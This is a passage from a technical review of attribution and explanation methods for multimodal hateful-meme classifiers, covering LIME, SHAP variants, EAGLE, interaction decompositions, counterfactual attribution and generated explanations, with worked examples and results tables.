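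No linear formula fits all four scores in the "not stupid" example, so LIME's result depends on their weights. If the full comment has weight 1, each single word ½ and the empty comment ⅒, the fit gives "stupid" 1.4 and "not" −1.6. With equal weights it gives 2 and −1. As the weight of the empty comment approaches zero, the result approaches occlusion's 1 and −2. LIME therefore describes the model's behaviour near the full comment, and the user sets how near by choosing the weights.

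KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, uses the same regression but replaces LIME's weights with

π(z′) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, s) × s × (M − s) ]

where M is the number of parts, s is the number present, and C(M, s) is the number of subsets of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty and the complete post, so the formula must match the model exactly on both. With ten parts, a subset of one weighs 70 times as much as a subset of five. With these weights and every subset included, the regression returns the Shapley values, 2 and −1 in the example.

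Even a rough linear fit can reveal that a classifier relies on a shortcut. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier that distinguished messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94 per cent accuracy. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism.

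LIME can't reveal a cause that isn't among the parts it removes, though. If a model calls every sepia photo "retro", no single superpixel is responsible. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the linear formula fits the altered copies and showing users the result, so that they at least know when the fit is poor.

### What replaces the missing part

Software can delete a word, but that may leave a fragment or a fluent sentence with another meaning. "You are not stupid" becomes an insult without "not". Software can also replace the word with a special mask token, or with a padding token, which normally fills out short texts to a standard length. In photos, software usually covers a region with grey or the average colour of its surroundings, or blurs it. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) blurs image regions and replaces words with padding tokens to test explanations of a vision-language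 model. A blurred skunk is still black and white, so a classifier may still respond to it. A grey rectangle hides the skunk completely but adds a shape that few ordinary photos contain.

Researchers disagree about whether a mask token is a good way to remove a word. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) turns "He is a green hand" into "He is a [MASK] hand" and argues that this cancels the word's meaning without making the input unnatural. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that a mask token stands for "no information" only in a model that learned to fill in masked words. Most large language models learn to predict the next token instead, and zero embeddings and padding are also unfamiliar inputs for them. The second argument is more convincing, because we shouldn't expect a model to treat a symbol as a blank if it wasn't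 trained to.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, object to explanations based on inputs unlike the model's training data. People expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, but its response to unfamiliar inputs depends partly on its random starting weights and its designers' settings. This objection differs from the common worry that nobody can tell whether a score fell because the model lost information or because the altered post looked strange. They reply to that worry that, for one particular trained model, replacing part of the input plainly caused the fall.

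For example, a model may be trained to rate single words as positive or negative. Masking the word leaves only a mask token, which never appeared in the rating data, yet every explanation compares the word's score with the score for that token. One remedy is to include randomly masked copies in training, which lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets. A platform could do this with its own classifier, but an outside auditor cannot retrain the model.

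For images, the choice of filler can change the explanation entirely. Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Activation-Deactivation*, looked for minimal sets of pixels that were enough for a network to recognise an ibex. With each of four fillers, they found a set with no part of the animal in it that the network still labelled "ibex". Each result is true of the network's response to those pixels on that background, but it doesn't explain much about why the network recognised the ibex in the original photo. No filler was consistently best across their three networks and three datasets.

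An alternative method leaves the photo unchanged and switches off the parts of the network that process the region to be hidden. The pixel sets it found kept their label more often when pasted onto other backgrounds, but at the strictest setting only about 20 per cent of the pastes onto other photos did so. The method also needs access to the network's internals and so far works only on convolutional networks.

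A generative model can also fill the gap. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) argues that this keeps altered photos close to real ones, whereas masking and blurring tend not to. Hasić and colleagues generate replacements for both the photo and the text, choosing ones that change the classifier's decision. They then check that the new decision holds when the generator reconstructs the edited photo several times. The drawback is that the attribution now depends on a second model. If the generator replaces the skunk with a rat, the hate score may not change, and the skunk will appear not to matter.

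Even when fillers are realistic, the scores depend on how they are chosen. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) distinguishes between using a single fixed filler, averaging over many fillers chosen regardless of the rest of the post, and averaging over fillers that fit the rest. In a collection of abusive comments, the words that fit "You people are so ___" are often insults. Averaging over those words gives "stupid" little credit, because its replacement is probably another insult. It gets more credit if the average is over words from the whole collection. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values using fillers that fit the rest of the input, but KernelSHAP usually ignores that condition to save computation.

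### Queries and repeat runs

In *LEMON*, Qin, Sloan and colleagues (2026) measured how much computation several methods needed on questions about photos. They tested CLIP, which scores how well a photo and a text match, and LXMERT, which combines the two through cross-attention. The LEMON method is a version of LIME that fits one formula to image regions and words together. DIME and MM-SHAP adapt LIME and Shapley values, respectively, to combined inputs. The last column of each half of the table is the rank correlation between repeated runs on the same input, where 1 means the same order.

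| Method | CLIP: queries | CLIP: seconds | CLIP: agreement between runs | LXMERT: queries | LXMERT: seconds | LXMERT: agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 324,000 | 51 | 0.99 image, 0.95 text | 3,400 | 99 | 0.71 image, 0.92 text |
| SHAP | 401,000 | 37 | 0.62 image, 0.96 text | 1,800 | 24 | 0.16 image, 0.73 text |
| DIME | 181,000 | 61 | 0.92 | 264,000 | 43 | 0.55 |
| MM-SHAP | 96,000 | 10 | 0.72 | 104,000 | 31 | 0.69 |
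| LEMON | 2,700 | 8 | 0.68 | 5,100 | 21 | 0.60 |

LIME and SHAP ran on the image and text separately, so their query counts and times are sums of the two runs. Their query counts differ by a factor of roughly 100 to 200 between the two models, probably more because of how the software called each model than because of the methods themselves. The times are a better guide than the query counts to how much computing a method needs on a researcher's own computer, but a developer who uses a hosted service may have to pay or wait for each query.

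The variation between runs is more troubling. At 0.16, two SHAP runs on the same photo rank its regions in nearly unrelated orders, so a user who requested the explanation twice could see different regions highlighted. Fixing the random seed would make the map repeat exactly but wouldn't make it more accurate.

*Shapley Values* (2025) helps explain this variation. If each part adds the same amount whatever else is present, KernelSHAP is exact once the sample contains enough different subsets to determine the coefficients. Its sampling error therefore comes from parts that change each other's effects, as "not" and "stupid" do, so posts whose meaning depends on a combination of parts are likely to need the most queries.

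*Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (2026) proposes never drawing the same subset twice. The sampling error then reaches zero once every subset has been scored. Until then, standard statistics for finite populations give a margin of error for each Shapley value. A heatmap could leave a region blank when the range around its value includes zero. These margins measure only sampling error, so they don't account for the choice of filler.

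### EAGLE

EAGLE searches for important regions instead of sampling at random. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, designed it for vision-language models. It divides the photo into superpixels and scores a set of regions S by adding two quantities for the output token it is explaining:

F(S) = p(token | only S) + [ 1 − p(token | everything except S) ]

The first term is high if S is sufficient to produce the token, and the second is high if S is necessary. When there are several tokens, EAGLE adds up their scores.

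Suppose a model answers "yes" when asked whether the skunk post is hateful. If the probability of "yes" is 0.8 with only the skunk visible and 0.3 with only the skunk hidden, the skunk region scores 0.8 + (1 − 0.3) = 1.5. A patch of fence might score 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.5. Using both terms helps when evidence is repeated. If the photo showed two skunks, hiding one might change the probability little, even though either could be sufficient alone.

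EAGLE starts with the region that has the highest score, then repeatedly adds the region that raises the score most until it has ranked them all. The size of each increase determines that region's brightness on the map. For N regions this takes ½N² + ½N evaluations, or 2,080 for the 64 regions Chen and colleagues used. On a model with seven billion parameters, explaining a caption took about seven minutes and used 18 gigabytes of memory. A gradient-based method took about one minute but used 97 gigabytes. TAM, the activation-map method, took about five seconds for a single word. EAGLE is therefore practical for an appeal or an audit sample but too slow for a moderator's queue.

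Chen and colleagues report that EAGLE scored higher than competing methods when they added regions to a blank photo in order of importance and tracked the probability of the output. On captions with the seven-billion-parameter model, it averaged 0.70, compared with 0.56 for the best competing method. But EAGLE's search maximises nearly this quantity, so a good score is partly a result of its design.

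Their experiment on mistakes is more informative. They examined wrong answers to yes-or-no questions about whether an object was in a photo, which resemble a moderation verdict. They used EAGLE to find the regions behind each error, then removed those regions to see whether the model's answer became correct. When at most 10 per cent of the regions could be removed, EAGLE fixed about twice as many errors as the best competing method on each of three models. In one case, a model missed a spoon partly behind a fork, but detected it once the head of the fork was removed.

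EAGLE also estimates how much a token depends on the photo. As it adds regions in order, it tracks how far the token's probability rises above its lowest point. If the probability of "yes" stays near 0.9 whichever regions are visible, the verdict comes from the caption, the prompt or language patterns the model learned in training. EAGLE doesn't separate these sources because it changes only the photo.

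## Dividing a decision between the image, the text and their combination

Because EAGLE changes only the photo, it can't show how much of the skunk post's score comes from the combination of photo and caption. Separate heatmaps of the two can't show this either. The photo's heatmap would probably highlight the skunk, and the caption's would highlight "immigrant" and "smell". A user couldn't tell from those maps whether the classifier had detected the comparison or had scored the photo and the caption separately, as a late-fusion classifier does.

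*SEMANTIFY* (Bandyopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a meme whose hidden meaning was racist. Integrated Gradients picked out "Mexican", "Child" and "Good", none of which is offensive. The paper's own system, which searches a language model's whole vocabulary for related words, returned "Racism", "Slavery" and "Refugees". These describe the meme better, but they are weaker evidence of what the classifier used because they were not in the post, so nobody can delete one and see whether the score falls. The team also tested how much the keywords helped a second model predict the classifier's output. On a 100-point scale, the best version of their system scored 2.7 and KernelSHAP about 0.05, so even the better keywords helped little.

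### Four scores for one post

A more direct approach is to score four versions of the post, pairing either the original photo or a neutral one with either the original caption or a neutral one. In this example, the neutral photo shows roses and the neutral caption is "Have a lovely weekend". The scores are invented for illustration.

| Version | Photo | Caption | Log-odds of "hateful" | Probability |
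|---|---|---|---|---|
| v(both) | Skunk | Original | 2.0 | 88% |
| v(image) | Skunk | Neutral | −1.5 | 18% |
| v(text) | Roses | Original | −1.0 | 27% |
| v(neither) | Roses | Neutral | −2.5 | 8% |

In the language of game theory, the image and the text are two players, and v is the payoff when a given set of them takes part. The Shapley–Taylor decomposition divides the difference between v(both) and v(neither) into three terms:

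Φ(image) = v(image) − v(neither)

Φ(text) = v(text) − v(neither)

Φ(interaction) = v(both) − v(image) − v(text) + v(neither)

The image gets −1.5 + 2.5 = 1.0 and the text gets −1.0 + 2.5 = 1.5. If these two effects just added up, the post would score −2.5 + 1.0 + 1.5 = 0, or 50 per cent. It scores 2.0, and the extra 2.0 is the interaction. The three terms add up to 4.5, the difference between −2.5 and 2.0.

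Replacing one modality at a time would not give this result. Agarwal proposes using such replacements to check explanations. If replacing the image changes the score a lot, the explanation of the image should change a lot too. In the example, replacing the photo lowers the score by 3.0 and replacing the caption lowers it by 3.5. These drops add up to 6.5 because each includes the interaction of 2.0. They are good measures of how much the decision depends on each modality, but not of each modality's share of the decision.

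Ordinary Shapley values do add up to 4.5, but they split the interaction equally, giving 2.0 to the image and 2.5 to the text. A classifier with no interaction could have the same two values. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) extended the averaging over orders to give combinations of parts their own terms. The older Shapley interaction index also has a term for each pair, but its terms don't add up to the total, as *Faith-Shap* (2022) points out. For the skunk post, they would be 2.0, 2.5 and 2.0, which again add up to 6.5.

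An interaction can also be negative. Suppose a post has a slur in the caption and a hate symbol in the photo. The log-odds are −2.5 with neither, 2.5 with either one alone, and 3.0 with both. The image and text then get 5.0 each, and the interaction is −4.5 because the two pieces of evidence are largely redundant. A caption that condemns the symbol can also produce a negative interaction, by lowering the score the symbol would otherwise get. The text's own term helps to distinguish these cases, since it is large for the slur and should be near zero for the condemnation.

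The size of the interaction also depends on the scale. With the probabilities in the table, the image gets 0.11, the text 0.19 and the interaction 0.51, so the interaction's share of the total rises from 44 to 63 per cent. Even if the effects added up in log-odds, the probabilities would show an interaction of about 0.12, because equal steps in log-odds are unequal steps in probability. *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP* (2026) avoids a similar problem in a cancer survival model by analysing the logarithm of risk instead of risk. Conversely, a late-fusion classifier that averages two probabilities has no interaction on the probability scale but can appear to have one in log-odds.

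### The same post against a grey rectangle

Suppose a developer uses a grey rectangle instead of the roses as the neutral photo. The original caption scores +1.0 with the grey rectangle, up from −1.0 with the roses, and the other three scores stay the same. The text's term becomes 1.0 + 2.5 = 3.5, and the interaction becomes 2.0 + 1.5 − 1.0 − 2.5 = 0. The image still gets 1.0 and the total is still 4.5.

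The post and the classifier are the same, but changing the reference input alone changed the explanation from "mostly the combination" to "mostly the caption".

Both results could describe the classifier correctly. The caption looks like a compliment beside roses, and the classifier lets it through. The classifier may treat a remark about how immigrants smell as hateful when there is no picture. The neutral caption scores −2.5 on grey as well, so grey rectangles don't raise the score by themselves. A user deciding whether to repost the same words without a photo needs the grey-rectangle result, while a user who wants to keep the words and choose another photo learns more from the result with roses.

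A developer can repeat the calculation with several references and report how much the terms vary. The glioma study does this, replacing missing inputs with the dataset's average representation and then checking the result against shuffled and all-zero replacements.

### EMAP and DIME

A classifier can have interactions that make no difference to its decisions. *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?* (2020) introduced EMAP to measure whether they affect accuracy. EMAP replaces a trained model's scores with the closest approximation that only adds a score for the text to a score for the image. For caption tᵢ and photo vᵢ, the approximation is

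f̂(tᵢ, vᵢ) = meanⱼ f(tᵢ, vⱼ) + meanⱼ f(tⱼ, vᵢ) − meanⱼₖ f(tⱼ, vₖ)

The formula adds the caption's average score with every photo in the dataset to the photo's average score with every caption, then subtracts the average over all pairings. For 1,000 posts, that takes a million model runs. If accuracy stays the same when these scores replace the model's original ones, the model's interactions between photo and caption were not improving its accuracy on that dataset.

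The four versions of the skunk post, including those with the roses, can be treated as a tiny dataset. The original caption averages 0.5, the skunk photo averages 0.25, and all four pairings average −0.75. The additive score for the original post is therefore 0.5 + 0.25 − (−0.75) = 1.5. The skunk with the neutral caption scores −1.0, the roses with the original caption −0.5, and the roses with the neutral caption −3.0. The additive version still flags only the original post, so accuracy doesn't fall, even though the Shapley–Taylor interaction is 2.0. A fall is unavoidable only with a more complex set of posts, for example when the same photo swap makes one caption hateful and another harmless.

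*Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?* found that when models with cross-modal interactions beat simpler ones, the interactions were usually not the reason. It recommends that researchers report the additive version's accuracy alongside that of the full model and single-modality models. This comparison would be useful alongside claims about hateful-meme classifiers, since a more powerful network can score better just by reading captions better. But it describes a model's performance on a dataset and does not explain why a particular meme was removed.

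*DIME* (2022) uses the same kind of split to explain single decisions. It separates the model's score into an additive part and a remainder, then applies LIME to each, so a user sees one set of highlights for what the photo and caption contribute separately and another for what they contribute together. For the skunk post, the remainder would be 2.0 − 1.5 = 0.5, a quarter of the Shapley–Taylor interaction, because DIME compares the post with the average pairing in the dataset instead of a chosen neutral post.

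### MM-SHAP, InterSHAP and LEMON

MM-SHAP estimates a Shapley value for each word and image region, adds up the absolute values within each modality, and reports each modality's share of the total as a percentage. If the skunk post had only two parts, the whole photo and the whole caption, the image would get 44 per cent and the text 56 per cent. With the grey rectangle as the baseline, the shares would be 22 and 78 per cent. MM-SHAP can show that a model makes little use of its images, but it can't show whether the model combines them with the text, because it has no separate category for the interaction.

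A model's text share, or how much it relies on text, has the advantage of not depending on accuracy. *MM-SHAP* (2022) could measure it even for a model that chose the wrong type of caption every time in a test. The model's text share averaged 62.4 per cent after training to answer questions about photos, while a version trained to find the object that a phrase describes had a text share of 56.0 per cent.

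InterSHAP keeps the interaction separate. It starts from the Shapley values of whole modalities and subtracts the part that comes from combinations. For two modalities, this gives 1.0 and 1.5 for the modalities and 2.0 for the interaction, the same as Shapley–Taylor. Some versions list the interaction as two entries of 1.0, one for each modality. The interaction's share of the total is 2.0 out of 4.5, or 44 per cent.

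InterSHAP also has a version for whole datasets, but it can hide interactions that differ in sign between posts. *MSCR* (2026), a study of models that combine sound and video, averages each term over the dataset before dropping its sign. If the interaction were +2 for half the posts and −2 for the other half, this version would report no interaction. A classifier that uses captions to recognise both insults and counterspeech could plausibly produce this pattern, so an auditor should also check how the interaction varies across individual posts.

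A single interaction score for the whole image and the whole text doesn't show which word goes with which part of the photo. *MultiSHAP* (2025) calculates an interaction between each image patch and each text token, so it could, in principle, connect "smell" to the skunk. With 49 patches and eight words, there are 392 pairs to estimate, and Qin and colleagues note that estimating interactions between pairs often requires more queries.

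Their own method, LEMON, gives up interactions to save queries. It chooses the coefficients β of its linear formula, one for each word or image region, by minimising

weighted squared error + λ(1 − ρ) Σₘ τₘ‖βₘ‖ + λρ Σⱼ|βⱼ|

The middle term penalizes each modality's coefficients as a group, so it can remove an entire modality from the explanation. Here ‖βₘ‖ is the norm of the coefficient vector for modality m, and τₘ adjusts for differences in size and variance. The last term removes single words or regions that contribute little. The settings λ and ρ control how much LEMON removes and at which level. One calculation therefore ranks both the modalities and the parts within them.

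With only two parts, equal weights and no costs, the formula would give the skunk post's image 2.0 and its text 2.5. These two coefficients include the interaction but don't show it separately, as with Shapley values.

Qin and colleagues compared the methods by removing parts in order of importance and measuring the average fall in the score. On CLIP, DIME scored 1.28, LEMON 1.10 and MM-SHAP 0.76. On LXMERT, they scored 1.41, 1.37 and 0.99. LEMON came close to DIME with a small fraction of the queries, so it is a reasonable choice for finding influential words and regions. It is a poor choice for a post like the skunk meme, where the main thing to explain is how the image and text combine.

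### Counterfactual Modality Attribution

Counterfactual Modality Attribution (CMA), which Hasić and colleagues proposed in August 2026, uses generated replacements instead of grey rectangles or manually chosen roses. For v(neither), it uses an edited post that the classifier labels differently from the original. The explanation consists of the three Shapley–Taylor terms and the counterfactual edits, which a person can inspect.

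Diffusion models generate the edits. An image diffusion model is trained to turn noise into realistic pictures in many small steps. CMA partly covers the original picture with noise and uses the model to restore it, either everywhere or within a small window, so the result differs from the original in places. CMA runs several candidates at once and repeatedly favours those that lower the probability of the original label. For text, a similar model hides whole lines or sentences and replaces them with others from its training data, favouring replacements that are plausible in context and lower that probability. The search uses only the classifier's scores, not its weights or gradients.

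CMA then keeps a few of the closest edited inputs whose label has changed, mixes original and edited modalities to get the four scores for each, and averages the results. If the search finds no edit that changes the label, CMA uses the candidate with the lowest score and marks the search as unsuccessful.

The method's search can change both modalities but doesn't have to, which is a weakness for memes. Suppose it swaps in the roses and leaves the caption unchanged. The edited caption is then the original caption, so v(text) equals v(neither) at −1.0, and v(image) equals v(both) at 2.0. The image gets 3.0, and the text and the interaction both get zero, although the post would be harmless with a different caption. Changing a single modality is most likely to be enough for posts whose meaning depends on the combination. CMA favours a set of references with different texts, which should reduce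 the problem, but it also penalises text edits. Users should check which modality the edits changed before interpreting a zero.

#### Tests with digits and chest X-rays

Hasić and colleagues first tested whether CMA could identify the modality a classifier relied on. They paired pictures of coloured handwritten digits with text records containing a number, and trained one classifier to report the number in the picture and another to report the number in the text. Both classifiers used the four-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. The researchers explained 100 inputs for each classifier and repeated the explanations three times. A hit means the explanation gave the largest share to the correct modality.

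They also planted shortcuts. A three-by-three-pixel mark in the corner of some digit pictures signalled a zero, and a "Site:" line in some text records revealed the answer. In a set of chest X-rays, the letters "RVS" stood for a hospital and signalled an abnormal result. They kept only the test cases in which the classifier followed the shortcut despite contrary evidence. They measured detection by how unusual the explanation was among the classifier's explanations. A detection score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Localisation is the overlap between the region highlighted in the explanation and the planted shortcut, where 1 is an exact match.

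| Method | Hits: image classifier | Hits: text classifier | Detection: digits | Detection: X-rays | Localisation: corner mark | Localisation: "Site:" line | Localisation: X-ray letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 99.7% | 40.0% | 0.774 | 0.655 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| MM-SHAP | 28.0% | 97.0% | 0.438 | 0.360 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| EAGLE | 67.7% | 93.7% | 0.808 | 0.995 | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
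| InterSHAP | 100% | 100% | 0.985 | 1.000 | None | None | None |
| CMA | 100% | 100% | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.84 |

MM-SHAP gave the text a larger average share than the image for both classifiers, so its 97 per cent on the text classifier is weak evidence of its accuracy. One possible cause of the larger text share is that MM-SHAP ignores signs when adding up many small values, which lets noise accumulate.

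InterSHAP identified the dominant modality as well as CMA did. On the image classifier, it gave the correct modality a slightly larger average share, 91.2 per cent compared with CMA's 87.7. The difference in detection on digits, 0.985 compared with 0.987, is too small to matter, especially since each group had at most 15 test cases (10 for the X-rays). These results give an auditor who only needs to know which modality a classifier relied on little reason to spend computation on CMA's search.

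CMA's clearest advantage is in localisation. InterSHAP treats each modality as a single part, so it can't identify a region within an image or text. MultiViz was the best competing method for locating the planted image marks, with overlaps of 0.56 on digits and 0.15 on X-rays. In one example, removing the corner mark changed the classifier's answer from 0 to 7, the digit in the picture, while editing only the text left it at 0. This is better evidence of a shortcut than a bright spot on a heatmap, because the user can see the edit and the changed answer.

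This method finds a cause most easily when it is a small, self-contained mark, but the insult in the skunk post isn't confined to one corner of the photo.

#### A commercial model, and the limits of the evidence

To show that CMA works without access to a model's internals, the team used it on Qwen3.8 Omni Flash through a commercial service. The model answered 47 multiple-choice dermatology cases, each with a photo and a description, and the service returned probabilities for the first token of the answer. The text's average share rose from 29.8 per cent in the third of cases with the shortest descriptions to 52.7 per cent in the third with the longest, while the image's fell from 41.8 to 16.1 per cent. The interaction's share was between 28 and 38 per cent. These figures are plausible, since longer descriptions contain more evidence. But the test is better evidence that CMA can run on a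 hosted model than that its shares are accurate, because nobody knows the correct shares for this model.

In another test, the researchers gradually erased one modality, and its share fell to zero. Once a modality is blank, though, the original and edited versions are identical, so its share and the interaction must be zero under the formula. Hasić and colleagues accept that the test shows sensitivity to damaged inputs and doesn't establish faithfulness.

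CMA takes 45 to 71 seconds to produce an explanation on one graphics processor, so, like EAGLE, it is too slow for a moderator's queue. An edited input also may not make sense, even if it looks similar to the original and changes the label.

The tests used digits and medical data, not media content, which matters especially for the text edits. Medical reports contain many stock sentences, so a system can replace one with another from the training data. Social media captions are often unique and depend on a single word, so a media version would probably need a different text generator, as well as an image generator that can produce realistic memes.

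### Occlusion on hateful memes

Bhaskar and colleagues provide evidence from actual memes in an analysis published with their FBHM benchmark in May 2026. They studied their best model, an eight-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3 that they had trained on misogynistic memes and then steered by adding learned vectors to its internal activations. Steering with 500 examples raised its macro-F1 on FBHM from about 47 to 75.

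The team took 50 correct flags, 50 false flags, 50 misses and 50 correct passes. They hid parts of each meme one at a time and recorded whether the model's label changed. One researcher then sorted the cases by which hidden parts had changed the label.

| What changed the label | Correct flags | False flags | Misses | Correct passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only hiding text | 2% | 4% | 10% | 18% |
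| Only hiding part of the image | 4% | 14% | 2% | 12% |
| Hiding either one | 10% | 20% | 54% | 24% |
| No single change | 84% | 62% | 34% | 46% |

For 84 per cent of the correct flags, no single occlusion changed the label. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that the model had fused the image and text into "an indivisible concept" and no longer relied on superficial cues in one modality. But repeated cues, such as two slurs in one caption, could produce the same result without fusion. The prompt also includes the caption as extracted text, so the model would still have a copy if only the lettering in the picture were covered.

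A verdict that depended on both modalities should be easy to overturn. In the invented example with the roses, replacing either the photo or the caption takes the log-odds below zero, so the skunk post belongs in the "hiding either one" row, which contains only 10 per cent of the correct flags. Small occlusions may preserve a photo's meaning, so this doesn't rule out fusion, but the 84 per cent is not good evidence for it.

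The false flags were also stable: 62 per cent survived every single occlusion. Bhaskar and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the overall patterns for correct and false flags (p = 0.092), although the stable share alone did differ (p = 0.023). With 50 cases in each group, there were too few to establish how large the difference is. A moderator shouldn't take a flag's stability as a sign that it is right. Of the 20 false flags on memes with disguised or distorted text, 16 were stable.

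The pattern was different for misses, the hateful memes that the model labelled "not hateful". In 54 per cent of them, hiding text and hiding part of the image could each change the answer to "hateful". Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that the model combined the modalities but gave too much weight to friendly wording or imagery. That could well explain a miss on a sarcastic meme with a kind caption. The model may also have been so close to its decision threshold that almost any disturbance changed the answer. Correct "not hateful" answers were easily changed too, which fits a model that leans towards "hateful" after steering on examples of which 70 per cent were hateful.

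Recording only whether the label changes makes these possibilities hard to separate. A drop in log-odds from 6 to 1 doesn't change the label, but a much smaller drop from 0.1 to −0.1 does. If the team recorded the log-odds for each meme with nothing hidden, the whole photo hidden, the whole caption hidden, and both hidden, they could calculate an interaction from the four scores.

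## Explanations generated as sentences

An interaction score can show that the skunk photo and its caption raised the hate score together, but not that they liken immigrants to a foul-smelling animal. Several recent systems for detecting hateful memes write sentences that can express this, but it is hard to know whether such a sentence describes the classifier or only the meme.

Developers can train a second model to explain a finished classifier, ask a model for its reasons after it gives a verdict, or have a vision-language model write out its reasoning before the verdict. The first two methods produce post-hoc explanations, because the label would have been the same if nobody had asked for an explanation. Reasoning written before the verdict isn't post-hoc, because the model uses it to choose a label.

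### How CAuSE explains a frozen classifier

*CAuSE* (Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, December 2025) uses a second model to explain a multimodal classifier without changing the classifier's weights. The classifier has an encoder, which turns a post into a single vector *c*, and a small network called the head, which turns *c* into label scores. CAuSE converts *c* into the format of a word embedding and gives it to GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, as its first token. GPT-2 then writes a sentence such as "offensive because it promotes harmful stereotypes", using only this vector and not the photo or caption.

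GPT-2 learns what to write from reference explanations. For the Hateful Memes dataset, GPT-4o drafted them, and people edited about half of those in the test set. The references give reasons why a meme is offensive, which may not be the classifier's reasons. Imitating them would therefore teach GPT-2 to write plausible sentences, so CAuSE adds three more terms to the training objective:

L = L(imitation) + L(label) + L(intervention) + L(weights)

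These terms require two extra networks during training. An aggregator compresses GPT-2's output into a vector the same length as *c*, and a copy of the classifier's head turns that vector into label scores. The label term penalises differences between the label probabilities from the copy and the original, and the weights term penalises differences between their weights. If the classifier mislabels a training post, CAuSE learns only to reproduce the classifier's label, because the reference explanation would justify a different label.

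The intervention term is the causal part. It works in three steps:

1. Run one post through both heads and record the activations of their neurons.
2. Run another post through both, but overwrite a random 20 per cent of the activations with the recorded values.
3. Compare the resulting label probabilities, *p* from the original head and *q* from the copy, and penalise the difference, Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*).

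Suppose that inserting activations from the skunk post into the version with roses raises the original head's probability of "hateful" from 0.3 to 0.8. If the copy gives only 0.4 after the same change, the penalty is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.4) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.6), or about 0.33. If the copy also gives 0.8, the penalty is zero. The copy must therefore match the original's responses to internal changes as well as its outputs on ordinary posts.

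Bandyopadhyay and colleagues argue that this makes the explainer a "causal abstraction" of the classifier, meaning that matching interventions on the two have matching effects. Their proof assumes that the heads are identical and that the networks between them reproduce *c* exactly. They derive the second condition only for an idealised case with two neurons.

Even if both conditions held, the guarantee might not extend to the words. The aggregator adds up GPT-2's scores for every word in its vocabulary, including words that weren't selected, rather than taking the finished sentence as input. Those scores could carry the information required by the copied head even if the sentence expresses something else.

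### How well CAuSE tracks the classifier

The simplest check is whether the explainer gives the same label as the classifier. On Hateful Memes, the explainer nearly always did for three of the four classifiers, but so did a version trained only to imitate the references. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues therefore devised a harder test. For each post, they find the most similar test post that the classifier labels differently. They then search for a change to *c* that makes the head switch to that post's label, and check whether the explainer switches too.

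Some altered vectors produce text without a recognisable label. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the percentage of usable outputs and the label agreement (an F1 score) among them. These are the results for Hateful Memes:

| Classifier | Imitation only: agreement | Imitation only: usable | Imitation only: combined | CAuSE: agreement | CAuSE: usable | CAuSE: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
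| CLIP+MFB | 83.0 | 10.2 | 18.2 | 55.4 | 50.1 | 52.7 |
| VisualBERT | 38.2 | 39.6 | 38.9 | 47.9 | 55.6 | 51.5 |
| FLAVA | 36.4 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 49.7 | 16.8 | 25.1 |
| Qwen-VL | 38.5 | 99.0 | 55.4 | 49.3 | 100.0 | 66.0 |

CAuSE has the higher combined score in every row. In 10 of 12 combinations of classifier and dataset, across three datasets, it also beat both this version and one with the label term added. But its agreement on hateful memes is 48 to 55, and random guessing would give about 50 if the two labels were equally common. For CLIP+MFB, the whole improvement comes from more usable outputs, while agreement among them fell. The evidence is better for judging whether a sentence follows from a photo, a task with three labels, where agreement was 67 to 87. All the results come from a single random seed, so small differences mean little.

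The test also compares only labels, not the reasons behind them. One antisemitic meme alludes to the six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust. VisualBERT flagged it, and CAuSE generated the explanation that it promotes negative stereotypes about Muslims. The labels match, so this counts as a success. But matching labels can't show whether VisualBERT confused the target, which would make the explanation faithful, or GPT-2 repeated a common phrase from its training.

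Bandyopadhyay and colleagues are more confident about another example. A classifier answered "yes" when asked whether a photo showed a storm, and CAuSE gave the reason "because it is black and white", which they take as a sign of a shortcut. This is a useful lead, but the obvious check would be to show the classifier the same scene in colour.

They also asked a vision-language model to rank explanations by how well they fitted the classifier's label and its LIME attributions, which comes closer to testing the content of the sentences. On Hateful Memes, CAuSE averaged 1.08 points and the imitation-only version 0.98, where a three-way tie gives each version 1 point. The lead is small and depends on both the LIME attributions and the model's rankings being accurate.

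### Reasoning before the verdict

*Demystifying Hateful Content* (Hee and Lee, 2025) introduced IntMeme in February 2025. IntMeme generates a written interpretation of a meme before classifying it. A vision-language model describes the image, then writes three sentences about the meme's message and any bias it conveys. Separate encoders turn this text and the meme itself into vectors, which a final layer combines to choose a label.

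The interpretation is therefore an input to the classifier, but the classifier can label a post without relying on it. Hee and Lee tried two vision-language models. With one of them, accuracy on a version of Hateful Memes was 68.2 per cent from the interpretation alone, 70.3 per cent from the meme alone and 71.5 per cent from both. A user who sees only the interpretation can't tell how much it affected the classification of a particular post.

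A sentence can be wrong about a meme and still informative about the classifier, as one IntMeme example shows. The meme showed a crowd with rainbow flags and implied that the people in it were mentally ill. The interpretation described it as being about mental illness in the community. IntMeme correctly flagged the meme, and according to LIME, the words "mentally" and "ill" in the interpretation contributed strongly. A moderator would be right to call the interpretation mistaken, but the classifier seems to have used it.

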